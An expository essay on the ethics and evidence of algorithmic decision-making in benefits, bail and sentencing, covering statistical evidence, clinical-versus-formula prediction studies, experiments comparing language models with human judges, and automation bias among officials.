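Frederick Schauer thought much of this debate rests on a mistake. His book *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003) defends generalizations as "an unavoidable feature of our decision-making existence". A draft chapter, *A Ride on the Blue Bus* (2001), begins with a real accident in Winthrop, Massachusetts, where a bus forced Betty Smith's car off the road at about one in the morning in January 1941. She could not identify the bus, but she could show that only one company had a licence to run buses on that route. In a civil case she needed only to show that her claim was more likely true than not. The court still refused to let a jury hear the case, because the chances were "not enough" without direct evidence about that bus.

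Schauer's chapter compares this with a puzzle from the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen. A rodeo has 1,000 spectators but sells only 499 tickets, so anyone in the crowd is 50.1% likely to be a gatecrasher. If the standard is "more likely than not", the organizers could win a suit against any spectator. Almost everyone finds that unjust, and many conclude that something is wrong with statistical evidence. Schauer replies that the numbers are incidental. The organizers assume that one person has a characteristic common in his group, as people do when they avoid pit bulls or charge teenage drivers more for insurance.

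So-called individual evidence also relies on generalizations. Geddes compares two kinds of evidence that an Uber hit a pedestrian. In one case, a witness who is right 80% of the time says it was an Uber. In the other, 80% of the ride-sharing cars in the area are Ubers. Most people find the witness more acceptable, but the witness's 80% is also a statistic, based on how often the witness has been right on other occasions. Liu and Liang (2020) quote Schauer's conclusion that "what appears to be an individualized analysis is simply an aggregate of stereotypes". Trusting the hospital's letter about Martin also relies on a generalization, as did believing Ana on the phone.

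This defeats individual justice in its strictest form. Binns had already accepted this point in *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2017), which suggests that apparent objections to generalizing may really be objections to generalizing too crudely. On that view, the office should ask how many people it misjudges, who they are, and what it would take to do better. Martin's complaint about the stroke still holds, because reading a letter takes very little effort. So does his complaint about reasons, because it was not about generalizing.

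A weaker form of the complaint about other people's conduct still holds. The hospital's letter exists because of something that happened to Martin, while the 80% figure would be the same even if he had stayed in bed. Both kinds of evidence involve generalization, but the truth about Martin can affect the result only through the letter. This is also why the concert fine seems so unfair, since the 99% figure hardly depends on whether you paid. A score based on a person's own past behaviour falls somewhere in between.

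Schauer's chapter also discusses how the law handles uncertainty. If a rodeo ticket costs a dollar, a statistician could charge every spectator about 50 cents. The benefits office could similarly take 80% of the penalty from each of the 100 absentees. The total would be right, but all 100 people would lose the wrong amount. Courts and offices rarely do this. They decide each case all or nothing, so the whole error falls on the 20 people with good reasons. Schauer is right that no method of deciding avoids error altogether, but the office still has to justify this arrangement to the 20, which is what Jorgensen asks of it. *Differences That Make a Difference*, a chapter on profiling by computer, similarly holds that statistical profiling is universal and not wrong in itself, but that even an accurate profile can be objectionable, and that the test is whether the practice places unreasonable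 burdens on people.

### Whether a more detailed model would help

If the office adds a column for hospital admissions, Martin falls into a group in which almost everyone had a good reason, and the software recommends paying him. The recommendation now takes his stroke into account, but the office is still judging him by what happened to other people, only in a smaller group. He does not mind because this time the comparison helps him.

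The extra column can also count against Martin. Suppose the office uses the model to predict whether claimants will keep their appointments over the next six months, and finds that 60% of people who have had a stroke miss several. The office therefore moves Martin to a stricter scheme. Although the model includes the relevant fact and uses it correctly, Martin, who has arranged lifts to every appointment, is worse off because other stroke patients miss theirs.

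More detail also cannot remove the uncertainty about events that are unpredictable even with complete information. In *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule*, Cen and Raghavan (2022) imagine officials deciding at birth whether to lock a child up for life because it might one day commit murder. Even a model with every fact available on that day would not justify locking the child up, because too much of what will affect whether it commits murder has yet to happen.

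They propose that nobody should presume a statistical rule fits the person in front of them. Before causing harm, the decision-maker must be sure enough that the person is not an exception, and the greater the harm, the surer they must be. A person can invoke this right without proving that the decision was mistaken. This helps a defendant denied bail, because he can never show that he would have turned up for his trial.

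Cen and Raghavan do not give a formula, but a simple one shows how the balance could work. Let p be the probability that Martin had no good reason, w the harm of stopping his money wrongly, and v the harm of paying him wrongly. Stopping the money does less expected harm than paying only if

p > w / (w + v)

If a wrongful stop is ten times as bad as a wrongful payment, p must be above 10/11, or about 91%. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer, and his maxim gives the same figure if it is read as a ratio of harms. The office's 80% is enough only if a wrongful stop is less than four times as bad as a wrongful payment, which is doubtful for a man with no savings.

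Jorgensen suggests that anyone who intends to harm a person needs confidence that is resilient as well as high, meaning that few further facts could lower it. The 80% estimate about Martin is not resilient, because one phone call to the hospital would overturn it. An office that reached 80% after speaking to Martin, his doctor and his family would have much stronger grounds for acting than one that reached 80% from the form alone. A more detailed model makes the estimate more resilient, but it can only use the kinds of information its designers thought of.

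How much of the complaint remains depends on whether the office is investigating the past or predicting the future. The office can investigate whether Martin had a good reason for missing an appointment. But it can only predict whether he will attend next month, based on his earlier behaviour, his stated intentions, or what other people did, and a better model will not change that. The office could instead wait to see whether he turns up.

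### Whether the process matters when the result is right

All of this concerns how to reach the right decision about Martin. In *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, Tasioulas asks whether anything would still be missing if a machine's decisions were as good as a judge's. He considers machines that replace appeal judges altogether, and assesses them by the value they seem best able to serve, which is that official decisions should match the law as people know it in advance.

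Tasioulas's main opponent is the law professor Eugene Volokh, who would accept an AI judge if its written opinions persuaded a panel of expert lawyers at least as well as those of human judges. His principle is that "what matters is the result, not the process". Tasioulas replies that law should respect people's ability to understand reasons and act on them, and that this depends partly on how a judge reaches a decision.

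Tasioulas begins with explanation, arguing that a machine can reach the right answer for reasons that do not justify it. Researchers found that one image program distinguished wolves from huskies by whether there was snow in the picture. A program could also produce a convincing legal argument afterwards, but if the argument played no part in the decision, it does not show that the law determined the result. Volokh accepts this limitation and asks only that an AI judge give reasons that support its decision. In his chapter, which he developed from a 2021 lecture, Tasioulas wrote that no tool had passed anything like Volokh's test. Software has since become much better at legal prose, but this does not answer his objection, which is about whether the stated reasons produced the decision.

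Tasioulas also thinks a litigant should have someone who answers for the decision. A human judge commits herself to following the law and takes responsibility for a particular ruling. The people who design a system are answerable for the system as a whole, but they did not decide Martin's case and may not have foreseen the result.

Tasioulas calls the remaining value reciprocity. A judge and a litigant can both weigh reasons, and in a trial each has to take account of the other's reasons. He illustrates this with Plato's two kinds of doctor. The slave doctor works by trial and error, prescribes without explanation and hurries off to the next patient. The free doctor asks questions, explains the illness and gives no treatment until the patient agrees. Plato means readers to prefer the free doctor, and Tasioulas thinks the slave doctor resembles a machine-learning system.

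Much of the value of reasons is practical. If Martin does not know why his money stopped, he can't tell whether the office had proof or went by the 80%, and he can't appeal effectively. Volokh could accept that. Tasioulas also claims that reasons and a responsible judge are worth having even when there is no error to find. He cites the psychologist Mandeep Dhami, who reports that offenders she has worked with would rather have a human judge than an algorithm, even knowing that the human might make more errors.

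Dhami takes the opposite view, and people whom an inaccurate judge has wronged may well agree with her. Tasioulas describes an American study of asylum cases assigned to judges at random, in which one judge admitted 5% of applicants and another admitted 88%. A refugee whom the stricter judge wrongly sent home may have had a hearing, a set of reasons and a named person responsible for the decision, but she would almost certainly have given up all three for the right result. Suppose that judges get 100 of every 1,000 appeals wrong and a machine gets 50 wrong. Keeping the judges would then mean 50 more wrong decisions so that all 1,000 people could have a human being answer to them. Whether machines do better has to be settled by evidence, but if they did, those 50 people could reasonably object that having a human answer to them did not justify the extra errors.

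Tasioulas allows that better results can outweigh the values of process, but he does not say how to weigh one against the other. He also allows that those values may be worth nothing if the decisions are systematically out of line with the law. He answers the objection that real judges also rationalize and evade responsibility by saying that a human judge at least might do better. His argument shows that the process counts for something, but critics of algorithms often want it to show more.

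With a recommendation system, an official can still explain the decision and answer for it, so these values need not be lost. But if the official clicks "accept" and then signs a letter of reasons that the software wrote, Martin would have an official to complain to and a written explanation, though neither the official nor the stated reasons would have shaped the decision.

### Treating like cases alike

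The asylum figures also count against leaving everything to individual assessment. In *Noise*, a book Tasioulas discusses, Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein use "noise" to mean unwanted variation in judgements. A judge may be harsher than her colleagues in general, or only towards certain kinds of people, or when she is in a bad mood because her football team lost. A fixed algorithm always gives identical cases the same answer. Arkansas replaced its nurses' judgement about home care for a similar reason.

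The maxim that like cases should be treated alike also comes from Aristotle. Schauer, in *On Treating Unlike Cases Alike*, considers it almost empty, because any two cases are alike in some ways and different in others. Martin, who was in intensive care, and a man who overslept both missed an appointment without calling, and someone has to decide whether the reason matters. Software can apply that person's choice identically a million times, but this does not make it a good choice. Schauer adds that institutions sometimes ignore even relevant differences on purpose, for the sake of stability and predictability. A pass/fail exam, for example, gives the best student in the class the same result as one who barely passes.

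Exceptions need not produce noise. Tasioulas points out that this depends on whether there are good reasons to depart from the rule and whether officials reliably recognize them. If every official excuses claimants who are in intensive care, Martin and the man who overslept get different results, but the system is consistent. There is noise only if one official excuses claimants who have had strokes and another does not. Under Aristotle's test, an exception must be one the lawmaker would have written into the law, so it would cover everyone in the same position. Once the office has excused Martin, it can add hospital admission to its rules and excuse the next patient without a special decision.

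Scholars disagree sharply about how many facts should count in sentencing. Hessick (2025), in *Equality and Justice*, discusses the late Dan Markel's argument from equal treatment in "Against Mercy". Hessick and Douglas Berman have argued for reducing a sentence whenever any theory of punishment would treat a fact as mitigating. Counting more facts can make a sentence fit the offender better, but it also gives two judges more room to differ.

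In American constitutional law, whether a fixed rule can decide a sentence depends on the severity of the penalty. As Cen and Raghavan recount, many states made the death penalty mandatory for certain crimes in the 1970s. Some juries refused to convict murderers because the sentence would be automatic. In 1976 the Supreme Court ruled that a court must consider the offender's character and record and the circumstances of the crime before imposing death. In 2012 it extended the idea to life sentences without parole for juveniles. Legislatures can still set minimum sentences for many lesser penalties, but these leave discretion with prosecutors, who choose the charge, usually in private.

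Consistency also has a drawback when the rule is wrong. Cen and Raghavan note that human employers make different mistakes, so a candidate whom one overlooks may impress another, whereas a hiring program that many firms use can reject the same person at all of them. This matters less for benefits, since Martin has only one office to apply to, but an error in that office's software would affect everyone in his position.

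Binns warns that individual justice will itself be unevenly distributed if people apply judgement to only some automated decisions. It may go to the claimants who phone, argue and send documents. An office that waits for people to ask for an exception could then miss some of those with the best claim to one, such as someone who cannot speak after a stroke.

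## Whether officials or machines judge unusual cases better

Critics of recommendation systems usually assume that a person who looked at the file would see what the software missed. An official who phoned Ana would hear about her partner, and one who read the hospital's letter would excuse Martin. In both examples the official looks, believes what he learns and is right, but officials can also see an exception where there isn't one. Researchers have compared expert judgement with simple formulas since the 1920s, and most of their results favour the formulas.

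### The professor's broken leg

The American psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic case for overriding a formula in his book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). In his example, an equation based on a professor's age, subject and introversion gives a 90% chance that he will go to the cinema tonight. His doctor then reports that the professor has just broken his leg. No sensible person would still rely on the equation, but a statistician had no reason to include broken legs in it, because too few people in the data had one.

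A broken leg is an unusually good reason to override a formula that predicts a man will go to the cinema. Anyone can check that the leg is broken, and a man who has just broken his leg almost never goes. Most facts that make an official hesitate are harder to verify and less decisive. In a 1957 essay, Meehl wrote that we should use our heads instead of the formula if the situation is as clear as a broken leg, and otherwise "very, very seldom".

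For example, suppose the equation forecasts that 1,000 people will go out tonight, and 900 of them do. Of the 100 who stay in, 20 have broken legs. A friend reviews the forecasts and correctly overrides all 20 of those. He also overrides another 100 because he hears that somebody has a cold or marking to do. If those facts make no difference to whether people go out, about 92 of these 100 go out anyway. He has corrected 28 forecasts and spoiled 92, so the number of correct forecasts falls from 900 to 836. To improve on the equation, he could make at most about 23 of the weaker overrides.

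In a 1989 review in *Science*, Meehl, Robyn Dawes and David Faust concluded that experts who are free to override a formula seem to find too many exceptions, so they make more harmful changes than helpful ones.

The friend's forecasts are worse on average, but everyone with a broken leg now gets the right one. A critic of algorithms might want this from an official, but the 92 people whose forecasts the friend spoiled matter too. If the forecasts decided who waited for trial in jail, some of them would be in jail because of a hunch. Critics therefore need to show how many false exceptions officials act on, as well as how many real ones they catch.

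### Experts against formulas

In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a way to predict which Illinois prisoners would do well on parole. He took 21 facts about each of 3,000 offenders, such as the type of crime and the number of earlier offences, and counted how many were favourable. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, report how this tally's predictions compared with those of three prison psychiatrists. The psychiatrists were slightly better at predicting success and much worse at predicting failure. They also left a sizable share of cases undecided.

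In a 1943 study, the experts had a bigger advantage in information. An equation predicted new college students' grades from two numbers, their school record and an aptitude score. College counsellors had both numbers, as well as personality tests, an eight-page form about the student's life, and an interview. They predicted women's grades about as well as the equation did, and men's grades less well.

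William Grove and four colleagues later collected 136 studies of this kind, on subjects from medical diagnosis to parole violations and bankruptcies. According to Grove and Meehl, the formula was clearly more accurate in 64 of them, the expert was clearly more accurate in 8, and the two were about equal in the other 64. They counted a difference as clear if it was about as large as 60% correct against 50%. The experts never had less data than the formula, and in most of the studies they had all of its data and more. Training and experience made little difference to the experts' accuracy. The eight studies that favoured experts had nothing obvious in common, so they do not show what kind of case is best left to people.

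In their full analysis, published in 2000, Grove and his colleagues found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. They also found that experts did relatively worse when their evidence included a clinical interview, which counts against the idea that talking to the person will correct a bad score. One likely explanation is that experts give a vivid impression from a conversation more weight than duller but better evidence.

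These results concern average accuracy. If one person in 50 has a broken leg, an expert who catches every one gains two percentage points of accuracy, far less than the gap Grove counted as a clear win. The analysis also left out studies that let experts decline the hardest cases while the formula had to predict them all. That made the comparison fair, but the 136 studies don't measure how well experts recognize which files need a phone call, which is a useful skill in a benefits office.

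Professionals often object that statistics describe groups, while each person they deal with is unique. Grove and Meehl respond with the example of a patient who is offered a risky operation and asks how often it works. He would not be satisfied if the doctor replied that percentages don't matter because nobody else is exactly like him. Grove and Meehl accept that the reference-class problem is real, but their example shows that averages are still relevant to individuals. However, if the patient mentions that he is allergic to the anaesthetic, the doctor should obviously stop quoting the general success rate.

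### Two judges, one file

Experts lose to formulas partly because they are inconsistent. In a 1974 study, Anthony Partridge and William Eldridge asked 50 American federal judges to sentence the same offenders from identical written reports. For one extortionist, the harshest sentence was 20 years in prison and a $65,000 fine, and the most lenient was three years and no fine. The judges had the same facts, so they can't have differed because one of them discovered something unusual about the man. They may have disagreed about how much some fact mattered, but the two sentences can't both have been right.

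Language models seem to vary less than human judges in the sentences they give. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compares the two, using the judges' average sentence as its benchmark because nobody knows the correct one. Every model came closer to that average than the judges did, and the study concludes that well-instructed models can sentence more accurately.

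The average sentence is a reasonable benchmark for ordinary cases, because harsh and lenient sentences cancel out, but it is a poor one for exceptional cases. If nine judges overlook a mitigating fact and the tenth gives a shorter sentence because of it, the tenth is furthest from the average and gets the worst score.

### Bail in New York

At a bail hearing, an American judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. The computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and four colleagues studied these decisions in New York City, where judges at the time could legally consider only whether the defendant would return to court. The researchers trained a model on several hundred thousand cases from 2008 to 2013. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), they estimated that if the model had chosen whom to release, the city could have jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with no more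 missed court dates. *Algorithmic and Economic Perspectives on Fairness* (2019), a CCC workshop report by computer scientists, economists and lawyers, notes that the simulation also pointed to smaller racial disparities.

Nobody can observe whether a person in jail would have returned to court. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, and it matters a great deal for unusual cases. For example, a judge might jail a man because he said in the courtroom that he was leaving the country, and the data would not show it.

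Kleinberg and his colleagues got around part of the problem by using differences between judges. The courts assigned cases more or less at random, so lenient and strict judges dealt with similar people. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80. The researchers use the model to pick the ten riskiest of the lenient judge's 90 to jail, then compare how many of the remaining 80 missed court with how many of the strict judge's 80 did. All of these defendants were released, so nobody has to guess what a jailed person would have done. When the researchers made this comparison with real cases, fewer people missed court in the group chosen with the model than in the group chosen by strict judges.

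The 41.9% figure depends on a stronger assumption, because it involves releasing people whom the judges had jailed. The researchers used released defendants with similar records to estimate how those people would have behaved. If the judges had good reasons for jailing them that were missing from the data, the estimate is too optimistic. So the study gives strong evidence that the model ranks ordinary defendants better than judges do, but weaker evidence about the man who announced he was leaving.

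The study also found more direct evidence against the judges. The researchers trained a second model to imitate the judges' decisions using only the recorded data, and it made better choices than the judges did. If judges had mostly been picking up useful facts in the courtroom, a model without those facts should have done worse. Whatever else the judges were responding to seems to have misled them more often than it helped.

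*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) suggests that the judges may also have been trying to do more than predict who would come to court. Many of them considered public safety and the seriousness of the crime, although New York law did not allow it. A judge who jails a dangerous man who would have come to court has made an error by the study's measure, but he would not consider it a mistake. A formalist, who thinks judges should apply the law as written, could say that the judges, unlike the model, did not follow the law.

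### How good the overrides are

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), by Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang, examines how well bail judges did when they overrode an algorithm's recommendation. Comparing judges with an algorithm over a whole caseload reveals little about the cases in which they think it is wrong. About 90% of the judges in the study did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the other 10% did better. Most judges' overrides were no better than random ones.

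The judges in the successful tenth were more likely to use relevant information that the algorithm lacked and less likely to overreact to something dramatic in the case, so they came closer to overriding the algorithm only for real exceptions. This supports the critics' claim that people can see what an aggregate misses, but it also suggests that most judges can't be relied on to do so. The study averages over all of a judge's overrides, however, so a judge in the unsuccessful 90% may have caught several real exceptions and cancelled out the benefit with bad guesses.

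### The Dane County trial

A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, gives a more favourable picture of human judgement. At the first hearing after an arrest, the judge there either releases the person on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or sets cash bail. A tool called the Public Safety Assessment uses age and criminal history to score the risk that the person will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime, and another formula turns the scores into a recommendation. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) gave the judge the scores and the recommendation in about half of the cases, chosen at random. Their paper, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analyses 1,891 cases from the interim data.

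| | Judge without the tool | Judge with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Tool and judge both chose a signature bond | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Tool recommended cash bail, judge chose a signature bond | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Tool recommended a signature bond, judge set cash bail | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| Tool and judge both chose cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |

The judge's decisions matched the tool's recommendations in about 70% of cases when the judge had not seen them and about 75% when the judge had. The judge imposed cash bail in about 25% of cases with or without the tool, which recommended it in more than a third.

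Randomisation also makes it possible to compare error rates without knowing what the people given cash bail would have done if released. Suppose the judge gives signature bonds to 75 of every 100 people in each half of the trial. Without the tool, 60 of the 75 come back to court. With the tool, 62 do. Because people are assigned at random, each half contains about the same number who would come back if released. With the tool, the judge must therefore have set cash bail for two fewer of those people. Two fewer of the people released also missed court, so the judge made four fewer errors per 100 cases.

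Ben-Michael and colleagues found no such improvement in the real trial, where the judge's error rate was the same with the tool as without it. The tool decided no cases alone, so they could only calculate upper and lower limits for how well it would have done. But the limits were narrow enough to show that the tool alone would have made more errors than the judge about missed court dates and new violent crime, mostly by setting cash bail for people who did not need it. A language model also did worse than the judge, though it dated from 2024 or earlier.

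The judge may have made fewer errors because she saw facts about individuals that the tool missed, or simply because she was more lenient. Suppose 20 of every 100 people would miss court. A tool that sets cash bail for 36 people, 12 of them correctly, makes 32 errors, because it sets bail for 24 people who would have come back and releases 8 who would not. A judge who sets cash bail for 24 people, 8 of them correctly, makes 28 errors. In both cases, one in three of the people given cash bail would have missed court, so the judge is no better at identifying them, but she makes fewer errors because she sets cash bail less often. The county could have got some of the same benefit by raising the tool's threshold.

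The tools also differed. The New York model learned from the city's own cases and could combine the data in complicated ways, whereas Dane County's used a fixed set of factors and a local rule for turning scores into recommendations. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre, 2026) reviews the research on pretrial, sentencing and parole decisions and finds that such aids have so far had at most modest effects on what judges decide before trial and at sentencing. A better prediction doesn't help much if judges ignore it or follow it in the wrong cases.

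### Software that can read the file

Unlike the formulas in most of these studies, a language model could read the letter from Ana's shelter. But it might give the letter too little or too much weight, so the question becomes how well it judges the facts it is given.

Posner and Saran tested this with an appeal that Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had already given to 31 American federal judges and 91 law students. It is based on a real war crimes case. A general supplied soldiers and equipment to an army that went on to kill civilians, and a court convicted him of aiding its crimes. He argues that the prosecution had to prove he specifically directed his help towards the crimes. Whether he is likeable is legally irrelevant.

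Spamann and Klöhn varied two things. In some versions the general regrets the violence and later helps to run a reconciliation commission, and in others he mocks the tribunal and shows no remorse. In some versions an earlier ruling says that specific direction is not required, which supports the conviction, and in others an earlier ruling says that it is. Posner and Saran gave each of the four combinations to OpenAI's GPT-4o 25 times. The differences they report between the groups imply these rates:

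| Share who upheld the conviction | Judges | Students | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier ruling supports conviction | 65% | 92% | 98% |
| Earlier ruling supports reversal | 86% | 60% | 76% |
| Sympathetic defendant | 56% | 77% | 90% |
| Unsympathetic defendant | 93% | 77% | 84% |

The defendant's character strongly affected the judges' decisions but not the students'. GPT-4o was slightly harder on the sympathetic general, but the difference was small enough to be chance. The students and GPT-4o upheld the conviction more often when the earlier ruling supported it. The judges upheld it more often when the earlier ruling went against it, an odd result that may be due to how few judges took part. GPT-4o and the judges disagreed most about the sympathetic general when the earlier ruling supported conviction. GPT-4o upheld his conviction every time, while only about 40% of the judges did.

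Posner and Saran call the model a competent judge that follows the law. The table supports a weaker description, because GPT-4o still upheld about three-quarters of the convictions when the earlier ruling favoured overturning them. That ruling was only persuasive, so judges did not have to follow it, and Posner and Saran suspect that the model leans towards upholding lower-court decisions. All 100 answers also come from one system, so they resemble one judge's repeated answers more than the answers of 100 judges.

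### A car crash with two possible laws

*Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) uses a more ordinary dispute than a war crimes appeal, taken from an experiment that Klerman and Spamann had run with 61 federal judges. A woman is severely injured in a car her friend is driving, and a court values her pain and other non-financial losses at $750,000. She would receive the full amount under Nebraska law, but Kansas law caps it at $250,000. The judge only has to decide which state's law applies.

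In some versions the case is in Wyoming, where a firm rule applies the law of the state where the accident happened. In others it is in South Dakota, where a looser standard applies the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the case. Klerman and Spamann took that to be the state where both the injured woman and the driver lived. They also varied where the accident happened and which of the two people was more sympathetic.

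By this measure, the judges followed the law 52% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5 did so in all 200 of its runs, and so did Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The more sympathetic person had no significant advantage with the judges or with either model.

The cap seems to have influenced the judges. They applied it in 31% of cases, although the law called for it in 46%. They avoided it more often under South Dakota's standard than under Wyoming's rule, which makes sense if they wanted the woman to receive full compensation and the looser standard gave them more room. Posner and Saran doubt that all of these decisions were errors. South Dakota's standard lists several connections to consider, and one judge who chose Kansas law pointed out that the accident, the car rental and the medical treatment were all in Kansas. GPT-5 applied the standard as if it allowed only one answer.

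Language models can be inconsistent on legal questions, despite a perfect score on one car accident case. In *Not ready for the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) found that models' interpretations of legal texts were unstable and matched human judgements poorly. Posner and Saran mention another 2025 test, by Andrew Blair-Stanek and Benjamin Van Durme, in which some models changed their answers on up to half of the legal disputes when asked the same question again. Both tests predate the newest models, which may be more consistent, but an office would need to check this on its own cases.

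### Whether ignoring sympathy is a fault

The argument for calling it a virtue is that two generals who gave the same help to the same army should get the same answer about whether that help was a crime. Regret might justify a shorter sentence, but it does not change what the law requires for a conviction. There is also a problem of honesty, because none of the judges mentioned sympathy in their written reasons. A defendant who lost because a judge disliked him would therefore have nothing to appeal against.

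Posner and Saran reject this view. The model decided like the students, they argue, so if following the law more closely made it a better judge than the professionals, students would be better judges too, and hardly anyone believes that. This argument is less decisive than they think, because experienced judges may be better than students at running a trial or telling when a witness is lying, and still be worse at ignoring a defendant's manner. Grove and his colleagues found that experience did little to make experts' predictions more accurate. Predicting behaviour differs from deciding an appeal, but the finding is a reason not to assume that whatever experienced people do differently is an improvement.

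Their better argument is that rigid obedience to a rule can produce results nobody wants. Legal realists, who hold that judges respond to policy and morality as well as to legal texts, regard some departures from rules as useful. A good example is the Kansas cap, which was still law when the judges took part in the car-crash experiment in 2017 and 2018. In 2019 the Kansas Supreme Court struck it down for violating the right to a jury trial. The court thus rejected the same cap that some judges in the experiment had avoided, though its reason was not the unfairness that probably bothered them. According to Posner and Saran, courts in fourteen states have struck down such caps.

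It is still doubtful whether avoiding the cap counts as equity in Aristotle's sense, which is meant for cases the lawmaker did not foresee. The Kansas legislature must have foreseen people with severe injuries and large awards, because a cap affects nobody else. A judge who avoids the cap is disagreeing with the rule rather than finding an exception to it. Martin's stroke, by contrast, was a real exception.

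Both experiments tested facts that the law deliberately excludes, namely the defendant's charm in the war crimes case and the driver's personality in the car-crash case. A good judge and an unfeeling one would both ignore them. Neither experiment included a fact like Martin's stroke. Ana's escape from her partner matters legally because it explains the facts that raised her score, and a model that is unmoved by a general's remorse might still handle her letter well. To learn whether officials or models judge such cases better, researchers would have to put rare and relevant facts in some files and touching but irrelevant ones in others, then count how often each group tells them apart.

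### Different instructions and newer models

Posner and Saran tried to make GPT-4o decide more like the human judges by telling it that real judges are influenced by sympathy and that it should take sympathy into account. It often wrote that the general's reconciliation work did not reduce his guilt. Sympathy still made no difference to the results, but the effect of the earlier ruling disappeared. Similarly, if an office instructed a model to "consider hardship", the word could appear in the model's reasons while its decisions changed in some way nobody had asked for.

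The researchers also gave GPT-4o Lon Fuller's 1949 story in which five imaginary judges apply different philosophies to the case of trapped cave explorers who killed and ate one of their party. It predicted that those judges would also disagree about the sympathetic general. When the researchers told it to adopt each philosophy itself, it upheld the general's conviction every time. As a realist, it gave policy reasons for the same result it had reached as a formalist.

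The defendant's character affected GPT-4o's judgment only when the model was asked to assess the trial court's decision as a legal scholar. The article says that GPT-4o then agreed more often with the conviction of the sympathetic general than with that of the other general. This is the reverse of what the judges did, yet the article also describes it as bringing the model closer to them. It is therefore unclear what the new instruction achieved, except that a small change of role altered the outcome of a criminal appeal.

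Newer models show no trend towards mercy. Posner and Saran repeated the war crimes experiment with several of them, some of which could process the entire file. GPT-4o had worked from summaries of the trial judgment and the earlier ruling because the originals were too long. A few newer models responded to sympathy, and Posner and Saran suggest that the summaries may have removed the sympathetic cues from GPT-4o's version. This is doubtful, because by their own account those cues appear only in the agreed facts and the lawyers' briefs, which GPT-4o received in full. Gemini 3 Pro processed the entire file and showed no sympathy effect. On average, its rate of upholding the conviction differed from the judges' by about 60 percentage points, compared with 21 for GPT-4o.

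The car-crash results show a similar pattern. GPT-4o followed the law in 90% of its runs, and some weaker models avoided the damages cap much as the judges did. The two strongest models, both from 2025, never avoided it. Their makers have since released better models, which may behave differently. But so far, better models have followed the written rule more closely, which helps a claimant like Ana only if the rule allows for her reason.

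Posner and Saran think the explanation may be that the models learn from judges' published opinions, which give legal reasons even when something else influenced the judge. The models therefore learn the official account of how judges decide. In a lecture reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner said he would want a human to decide any case that could go either way, so that people could argue about the choice.

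The two authors can imagine AI deciding low-stakes disputes that only need a rule applied mechanically, with human judges reviewing the decisions. Someone would first have to separate these disputes from the others. Ana's claim would probably have been classed as mechanical, because nothing on her form suggested otherwise.

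## How a recommendation turns into the decision

Formally, the software in the office handling Ana's case only makes recommendations, and the official can still phone her, believe her and pay her. This discretion helps Ana only if he uses it, and officials in some public services have accepted almost every recommendation they received. A cognitive bias may explain part of this, but an official who reasons well can also find it easier or safer to click "accept".

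### Bias, time and paperwork

Psychologists used simulated cockpits for much of the early work on automation bias. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave students a flight task with reliable instruments. Some also had a computerized aid that usually told them when they needed to act. When the aid failed to announce an event, the students who had it missed the event about 41% of the time, compared with about 3% for those who had only the instruments. When the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted, about 65% of the students followed it.

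Ana's official could make either mistake. He could hear a convincing account of why she moved and still withhold her payment because the screen shows "high risk". Or he could pay a man with an obviously forged tenancy agreement because the man's score was 20% and no warning appeared.

Lack of time has much the same effect on an unbiased official. An official with 40 files left would need ten hours to call everyone at 15 minutes a call. Software can also use up the time it is supposed to save. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (Saxena and Guha, 2023) describes two years of fieldwork at an agency where caseworkers collected data for the algorithms, then did extra work to repair the disruption the algorithms caused.

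The official often has no other basis for a decision. If his screen shows only Ana's form and her score, he may feel uneasy about the score but can't say what is wrong with it. He has no more information about Ana than the model has, and less about past claims.

Some offices also ask for a written reason only when an official departs from the recommendation. *Bias in the Loop* (2025), by Jacob Beck, Stephanie Eckman, Christoph Kern and Frauke Kreuter, suggests that even a small extra task can make people less likely to reject a wrong suggestion. In its experiment, 2,784 people checked AI-generated suggestions in a data task. Those who had to correct the errors they flagged accepted more wrong suggestions than those who only had to flag them.

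### What an override can cost the official

The last pressure is fear of blame. In *El Estado algorítmico y la abdicación del criterio humano*, a Spanish law article on risk scores, Martínez Cristóbal (2026) argues that an official who overrides the software and is wrong takes the whole blame. If the official follows it and someone gets hurt, superiors treat the mistake as a fault in the protocol or an ordinary statistical error.

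Suppose the official handling Ana's case has phoned her and now thinks there is only a 3% chance that she is a fraudster. The table uses invented numbers to show how many hours of trouble each outcome would cause him.

| | Ana is honest (97%) | Ana is a fraudster (3%) | Average cost to him |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept and withhold payment | 1 (answering her complaint) | 0 | 0.97 |
| Override and pay | 2 (writing a justification) | 42 (the justification and an inquiry) | 3.20 |

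He is better off withholding the money, even though he is 97% sure that Ana is honest. The table leaves out what happens to her. If he counted her unpaid rent as equal to even three hours of his own trouble, paying would be the better choice.

Let c be the cost of writing the justification, B the further cost of an override that goes wrong, b the cost of wrongly following the software, and q the chance that the override goes wrong. A purely self-interested official overrides only if

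c + qB < (1 − q)b

Here c is 2, B is 40 and b is 1, so the condition fails even when q is zero. He would withhold money from a woman he knew to be honest to avoid the paperwork. If the office dropped the written justification, or required one for every decision, he would override the recommendation when q was below 1/41, or about 2.4%, so at 3% Ana would still not get her money.

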